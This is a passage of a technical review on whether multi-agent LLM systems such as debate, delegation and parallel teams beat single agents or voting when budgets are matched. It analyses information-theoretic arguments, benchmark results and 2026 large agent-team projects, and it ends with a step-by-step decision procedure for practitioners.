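Tran and Kiela explain the single agent's advantage with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the right answer, $C$ everything a single agent can read, including its reasoning so far, and $M$ the messages that agents pass to each other. Agents produce $M$ from $C$, so $M$ can't contain more information about $Y$ than $C$ does:

$$I(Y;C) \ge I(Y;M), \qquad P_e(C) \le P_e(M)$$

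Here $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, and $P_e$ is the lowest error rate any method could achieve from its input. The second inequality holds because someone with $C$ can imitate any method that uses only $M$ by generating the messages and applying the method to them.

The proof is correct, but it describes an ideal reader with unlimited computation. Such a reader would gain nothing from working out 4,729 × 8,316 on paper, since the numbers already determine the product, whereas a language model usually benefits from writing out the steps. Wang and colleagues also found with self-consistency that voting over samples raises accuracy. If the argument held for real models, neither voting nor step-by-step reasoning would ever help, because both only process what is already in the context.

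The budget doesn't appear in the proof either. A single agent imitating a group would have to write all the group's messages, which takes tokens.

The inequality also compares $C$ with messages alone, whereas agents in a debate normally see the question too. If they all have the same evidence, their messages add no information, but the agents still have the question. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this version and points out that it doesn't imply that either debate or voting is better for models with limited computation. If agents have different documents, or are different models with different knowledge, their messages can contain information that a single agent lacks, and the inequality no longer applies.

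A weaker form of the argument is plausible, since one agent can leave out something that the next one needs. Tran and Kiela looked for this in Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning on MuSiQue. The sequential system got 124 questions wrong that the single agent got right, and in 23 of these (19%) it had written the right answer in its reasoning but left it out of its final answer. However, the single agent made the same mistake on 9 of the 72 questions (13%) that only the sequential system got right, so answers can also get lost within one agent's reasoning.

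Their theory allows multi-agent systems to win when a single agent can't use its context properly. To test this, they damaged Qwen's reasoning text before it wrote an answer. The sequential multi-agent system beat the single agent when they masked 70% of the words or replaced 70% of the tokens with random ones, but the single agent was ahead at 30%. The single agent also stayed slightly ahead when they deleted 70% of the words, and stayed ahead at every level when they added irrelevant sentences. The theory doesn't predict how much damage it takes for the multi-agent system to win, and ordinary reasoning is rarely so badly damaged.

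### Two results that favour exchange

*MADIAVE* compared debate with voting at ten model calls each. GPT-4o had to infer product attributes from a picture and a title, using either a vote over ten answers or a five-round debate between two agents. The headline result is 87.9% for debate and 86.7% for the vote, but the debate figure combines the best round for each type of product, so no single debate setup achieved it. For the full five rounds, the study reports 86.8%, although its scores for the individual product types imply 87.2%. At equal calls, debate therefore led by 0.1 or 0.5 points, depending on which figure is used.

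A shorter debate provides stronger evidence for a gain. Two agents debating for two rounds scored 87.4% with four calls, 0.7 points more than the vote with ten. By the PACE rule, this supports a gain at equal calls. The study deliberately didn't match tokens, but second-round calls used only about 24% more tokens than first-round calls, so the four calls probably used fewer tokens than ten separate answers. However, the lead is only about 12 of 1,610 products, and two rounds was the best of four settings on the same test. The debate also took 8.0 seconds, compared with 3.7 for one answer, while a service could run all ten votes at once.

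Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, found the opposite order from most other studies. They gave Llama 3.1 70B 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro and compared methods by estimated GPU time, up to about 20 times that of one answer. The best results were:

| Method | Best configuration | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | One step-by-step solution | 64.3% |
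| Vote | 10 samples | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 copies, 4 layers | 71.4% |

Each score has a margin of error of about three points, so debate's 1.3-point lead over the vote could be due to chance. Mixture-of-agents led by 2.7 points, and it also did well on a second benchmark and with a smaller model. Wunderlich and colleagues recommend voting only when the budget is at most three times that of one answer. A single agent that criticised and refined its own answer did worse than one that answered once, in contrast to self-correction by groups of ten.

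They also picked the best configuration of each method using the same questions on which they reported results. Debate and mixture-of-agents each have two settings to vary, while voting has only the number of samples. Trying more combinations gives a method more chances of a lucky high score.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies matched different resources, and they also used different baselines.

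| Study | What it matched | Single-model baseline | Debate compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | Number of answers | Vote of nine | 2.3 points behind on one task, level on three |
| Sajjadi Mohammadabadi | Total tokens | Vote of about 16 | 1.5 points behind, within the noise |
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Agents and rounds | Ten agents revising alone | 1.7 to 27.6 points behind |
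| Tran and Kiela | Limit on thinking tokens | One line of reasoning | At 10,000 tokens, 3.0 points behind on open models, 1.7 ahead on Gemini |
| *MADIAVE* | Number of calls | Vote of ten | 0.1 to 0.5 points ahead |
| Wunderlich and colleagues | Estimated GPU time | Best vote | 1.3 points ahead, within the noise |

Comparing debate with a single model at an equal number of calls favours debate, because it ignores how much text the models read. Comparing them at equal GPU time counts that reading, but each token read adds much less time than each token written. A model can process many input tokens at once, but it writes one token at a time and has to load its parameters from memory at every step. On the hardware that Wunderlich and colleagues assume, writing one token takes as long as reading about 12.5.

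Suppose four agents debate for two rounds with a 200-token prompt and 300-token answers. This debate uses as many total tokens as 15 independent samples, but only as much GPU time as nine. Both measures are valid. GPU time may matter most to someone who runs their own hardware, while price is the better measure for someone who pays per token.

The choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement. Voting levelled off at about ten samples in the tests by Wunderlich and colleagues, so five more would probably not have closed the gap. When debate is compared with a baseline that takes as little compute as a vote, most of the remaining differences are small enough that a different choice of questions, prompts or settings could reverse them.

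Debate fell furthest behind a single model when it used small models that were easily misled, such as Ministral on mathematics. The most promising results for debate at a range of budgets came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, but its thinking tokens are also the hardest to count.

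## When is exchange between models worth paying for?

In most of the matched comparisons, every agent received the same question and evidence, so no agent knew anything the others lacked. According to Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, exchange could offer more if the agents hold different evidence, if they are different models that make different mistakes, or if an outside check filters the changes they make. People who build agent systems give two other reasons for using several agents: the material may be too long for one model's context window, or the task may divide into parts that agents can work on at the same time.

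### What a message can add

Let $Y$ be the right answer, $X_{\text{shared}}$ the evidence that every agent receives, $X_i$ the evidence that only agent $i$ receives, and $H$ the transcript of the whole exchange. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves that

$$I(Y; X_1,\dots,X_K \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad I(Y; H \mid X_{\text{shared}}) = 0$$

$I$ again measures information, now for someone who already has the shared evidence. If the private evidence adds no information about the answer, neither does the transcript, because the agents produce it from their evidence and from randomness unrelated to the answer. Like Tran and Kiela's inequality, this result concerns information, not the benefits of extra computation.

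Pieces of private evidence that are useless separately can settle a question when combined. Suppose three agents each hold one random bit (0 or 1), and the right answer is 0 if the sum of the bits is even and 1 if it is odd. Knowing only one or two of the bits doesn't help predict the answer, because the missing bits are equally likely to make the sum even or odd. If each agent guesses at random, a majority vote is right half the time, however many guesses it includes. If each agent announces its bit, all three can work out the answer.

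### Evidence split among agents

Real models may fail to share what they know. In the split-evidence experiment described earlier, called Hidden Profile, all five agents saw evidence for a wrong candidate, and each held two private criteria that favoured the right one. Debate scored 18.2%, against 1.0% for a vote using about as many tokens. That vote was a weak baseline, because adding samples made the group more likely to settle on the wrong candidate. A vote over only five samples scored 7.7%.

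Debate was also less accurate than random guessing and a placebo debate in which agents read messages about other questions, both of which scored roughly 25%. The placebo wasn't an exact control, since it used 48% more tokens and its messages mentioned the same four candidate names. In the logs, when an agent and its four peers all named the wrong candidate, the agent abandoned that candidate 4.4% of the time in the real debate and 63.0% in the placebo. The placebo seems to have done better because the unrelated messages scattered the agents' answers, which moved accuracy towards chance, while the real messages kept the agents on the same mistake.

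The agents also left out much of their evidence. The share of questions on which every agent mentioned both of its private criteria was only 6.0%. In a smaller test with DeepSeek-R1 14B, debate got none of 50 questions right, although one agent with all the evidence got all 50 right. Private reasoning made up 94% of that model's text.

A single Llama agent that saw all the evidence did far better than the debate and used a small fraction of the computation. So when the evidence fits in one context and can be shared, giving it all to one agent is much better than asking several agents to discuss it. If privacy rules or length prevent this, asking each agent to list its facts before it recommends an answer might prevent some of the debate's failures.

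### Material too long for one context

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a system in which a lead agent splits a research question among subagents, which search in parallel and report back. The subagents work on different parts of the question, so this is delegation rather than debate. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test, presumably a relative improvement. One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found the answers by dividing the companies among subagents, while the single agent failed with slow, sequential searches.

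The software developer Simon Willison quotes figures for token use from the same account. An agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system uses about 15 times as many. The team would then use almost four times as many tokens as the single agent, although these figures are general averages, not measurements from the research test. Anthropic attributes the team's advantage mainly to this higher token use. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

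Under the PACE rule, the 90.2% gain doesn't show that delegation beats a single agent at equal token use. But a single agent may be unable to make good use of four times as many tokens, because its context fills up with search results. A fairer baseline would be a single agent that writes notes, clears its context and continues, with the same total token budget as the team.

Delegation can also reduce the amount a system reads. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* recommends it for side tasks that don't need the full context of the main task, such as finding out how an existing program handles logins. Suppose a side task requires reading 50,000 tokens, and the result can be summarized in 500. If the main agent makes 20 more calls, keeping everything in its context adds a million input tokens, while keeping only the summary adds 10,000. Prompt caching would narrow the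 difference in price, but the summary would still leave more room in the context window for reasoning.

Coordination between agents uses extra tokens, which counts against this saving. *Anthropic Shares Multi-Agent AI Framework for Developers* (Coleman, 2026), a report on guidance that Anthropic published in January 2026, states that multi-agent systems use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. The extra tokens come from copying context to several agents, sending coordination messages and summarising results for handovers. In October 2026, Anthropic advised developers that they can improve quality and reduce cost and delay by using fewer subagents and instead giving the main agent information and tools as it needs them.

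Noisy material is a weaker reason than long material for using several agents. Tran and Kiela found that a multi-agent system had an advantage only after they masked or replaced most of a model's reasoning text.

### Tasks that divide into parallel parts

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks that require an agent to use tools over several steps. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team:

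- **Independent:** agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- **Decentralised:** agents read each other's work and debate until they reach a consensus.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs the agents, which can also message each other.

One model was unavailable for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, benchmark and design. The table gives average success rates on five of the benchmarks. Rates marked "about" are calculated from published percentage changes.

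| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1%, centralised | about 55%, independent |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7%, decentralised | about 21%, independent |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52.2% | 51.1%, hybrid | 44.4%, independent |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6%, hybrid | 17.0%, independent |
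| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4%, decentralised | about 56%, independent |

On the sixth benchmark, Terminal-Bench, which includes tasks such as system administration, a single agent scored 34.4%, independent agents 35.0% and a centralised team 27.8%. In relative terms, the results range from a gain of 80.8% on Finance Agent to a loss of 70.0% on PlanCraft, with an average loss of 0.3%.

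Task structure helps explain the range. In a financial analysis, one agent can study company filings while others read the news or assess the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combines their findings. To craft a wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the ingredients and crafts the item. A team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting agent did necessary work.

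Kim and colleagues describe the budgets as matched, but the teams appear to have used more tokens. Debate averaged 26.1 turns and a single agent 7.2. Their overall success rates were similar, at 47.7% and 46.6%, but debate had 23.9 successes per thousand tokens on the paper's scale, compared with 67.7 for the single agent, which implies that debate used about 2.9 times as many tokens. The teams' losses are therefore stronger evidence than their gains, since they did worse despite using more tokens. The study also has no majority-vote baseline, because the independent agents didn't vote.

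#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all 260 combinations. With every variable measured in standard deviations from its average, the predicted benefit of a larger team is proportional to

$$0.040 - 0.236\,P$$

where $P$ is the success rate of a single agent. The benefit reaches zero at $P = 0.17$, which they convert to a success rate of about 45%. Above that level, they expect additional agents to lower performance, because there is less left to improve and the cost of coordination remains.

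The table only partly fits this pattern. A single agent scored well above the threshold on Workbench, yet debate improved on its score. On Terminal-Bench the single agent scored below the threshold, but independent agents gained only 0.6 points and the centralised team lost 6.6.

The statistical support for the threshold is also weaker than it first appears. When Kim and colleagues allowed for similarities between results on the same benchmark, the term that produces the threshold was no longer significant. They cite another term, the single agent's success rate on its own, as robust support, but it shows only that teams tend to do better on benchmarks where a single agent does better, not that adding agents stops helping.

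The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. Each combination used only 20 tasks, so the individual scores have margins of error of about 20 points. In the 2026 journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, Kim and colleagues call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The threshold is a useful warning against adding agents to a task that one agent already does well, but testing a team directly is more reliable.

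#### How large should a team be?

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve that predicts 157 turns for ten agents, about 22 times as many as for one. In their tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven, while debate among Gemini 2.5 Pro agents worked best with fewer.

For teams of agents that build software, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. Total token use kept rising as teams grew, so a team of eight may not be the cheapest. For example, if each of four agents uses 120,000 tokens and each of eight uses 100,000, the larger team uses fewer tokens per agent but 800,000 in total, compared with 480,000 for the smaller team.

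Software tasks can also look easier to divide than they are. In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the computer scientist Diyi Yang reports that the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share the work. Two agents can write separate parts correctly and still make incompatible assumptions about how the parts connect.

### Different models with different errors

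A second model can catch a mistake that copies of the first would all repeat. Ferreira and colleagues found that mixed teams overturned 63.7% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. But a vote over more answers from the same models did slightly better than mixed debate.

The additional model also has to be capable enough to help. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi added Qwen2.5 7B to a system based on Llama 3.1 8B, which reduced the correlation between the agents' errors by 0.175 but raised voting accuracy by only 0.3 points. When Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models on BrowseComp-Plus, centralised teams averaged 12.6 points below teams using only the strong model. Mixed debates scored 2.0 points higher, mostly because of the stronger model.

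The clearest gain from mixing models was HCP-MAD's 3.5 points on MMLU, but some or all of it may come from having both models' answers rather than from discussion.

### Answers that tools can check

A reliable check lets agents keep good changes and reject bad ones. In Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's model of drifting accuracy, suppose that a wrong agent proposes a right answer with probability $g$ and a right agent proposes a wrong one with probability $b$. If a tool accepts a share $a_g$ of the good changes and $a_b$ of the bad ones, accuracy $p$ rises when

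$$(1-p)\,g\,a_g > p\,b\,a_b$$

With $g = 0.3$, $b = 0.1$ and no check, a group that starts at 90% accuracy falls to 84% after one round. If a tool accepts 90% of the good changes and 5% of the bad ones, accuracy rises to about 92%. If the tool still accepts 90% of the good changes, the round improves accuracy only when the tool accepts fewer than 30% of the bad ones.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested debate on 80 Python problems, with the evidence split among agents. Debate with a check scored 8.7 points higher than a version with unrelated messages, but the result is inconclusive because the 95% interval runs from -1.3 to +18.8 points.

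A single agent can use the same tool, so both systems should have it in a fair comparison. Otherwise the tool may account for the whole gain. In one of the audited studies, a multi-agent system scored 96.5% and its baseline scored 57.0%, but they didn't have the same tools.

### Large agent teams in 2026

The largest published projects involve work that can be divided among agents and checked automatically. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a team of agents had written a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The agents used about six billion output tokens. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group whose members helped build the platform, says the work took 11 days and counts 29,500 intermediate theorems and 13 million lines of code. The agents therefore used about 200,000 output tokens per intermediate theorem.

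The platform organised the proof as a tree of statements, so agents could prove separate statements at the same time and build on each other's results. Lean rejects invalid proofs, so they can't spread through such a system the way a persuasive but wrong argument can spread in a debate. Lean can't verify that a formal statement expresses what its writer meant, so that still has to be checked separately.

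In November, Anthropic repeated the feat with 1,000 agents, which used an early version of Claude Fable 5.2, general tools and a shared database (Martin, 2026, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*). One agent led the other 999 without human direction, and the work took 30 hours, according to *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème* (Imperatrice, 2026).

The second run was almost nine times as fast, but the two runs had only their goal in common. The November team had a newer model, different tools and many more agents, and it was repeating something the first team had shown was possible. It may also have done more work in total. If all 1,000 agents ran for the full 30 hours, they worked 30,000 agent-hours. The first team had dozens of agents, and would have needed about 114 running for all 11 days to match that.

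These results support using teams to save time, because one agent writing 100 tokens per second would need almost two years to write six billion tokens. The results don't show that a team needs fewer tokens than a single agent, or how much the agents gained from messages beyond what they gained from the shared list of proved theorems.

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a 100,000-line compiler over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can build Linux for three types of processor. This is a demanding practical test, but the figures don't compare the team with a single agent given the same budget.

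### A decision procedure

Someone deciding whether to pay for several agents could proceed as follows:

1. Decide which resource matters most, such as money, total tokens or time, and set a limit. Collect a few hundred typical tasks with known answers or a reliable way to grade them. Use some to choose settings and keep the rest for the final comparison.
2. Test one agent with all the evidence, the necessary tools and enough room to reason. If it meets the required accuracy within the limit, use it.
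3. If answers can be counted, test a vote that uses the whole budget. A vote with only one sample per debating agent is too weak a baseline. For essays or plans, generate several drafts and have one further call choose or combine them.
4. If a program can check the answers, let the single agent use it to test and revise its work. Give the same program to any team in later comparisons.
5. Look for a specific reason to use a team: evidence that can't be combined, material that overflows one context, parts that can proceed separately, or a deadline that one agent can't meet. Without such a reason, keep the best system from the earlier steps.
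6. Build the smallest team that addresses that reason. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest pattern that could work. For split evidence, have agents report facts as well as conclusions. For divisible work, give each agent a separate part and have a coordinator or program check how the parts fit together.
7. Compare the team with the best single-agent system on the reserved tasks, at the same limit. If the two systems differ in correctness on 15% of 400 tasks, the margin of error is about 3.8 points, so a two-point lead could be due to chance. Allow for the number of designs tried. In a simulation by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi in which none of 20 designs had a real advantage, ignoring the search produced a false gain 24.6% of the time.
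8. If the team is more accurate but costs more, calculate the price of each additional correct answer. A system that costs three cents more per task and gets two more tasks right out of 100 costs $1.50 per additional correct answer. Repeat the comparison when a new model comes out, because one agent may then be able to do the work alone.
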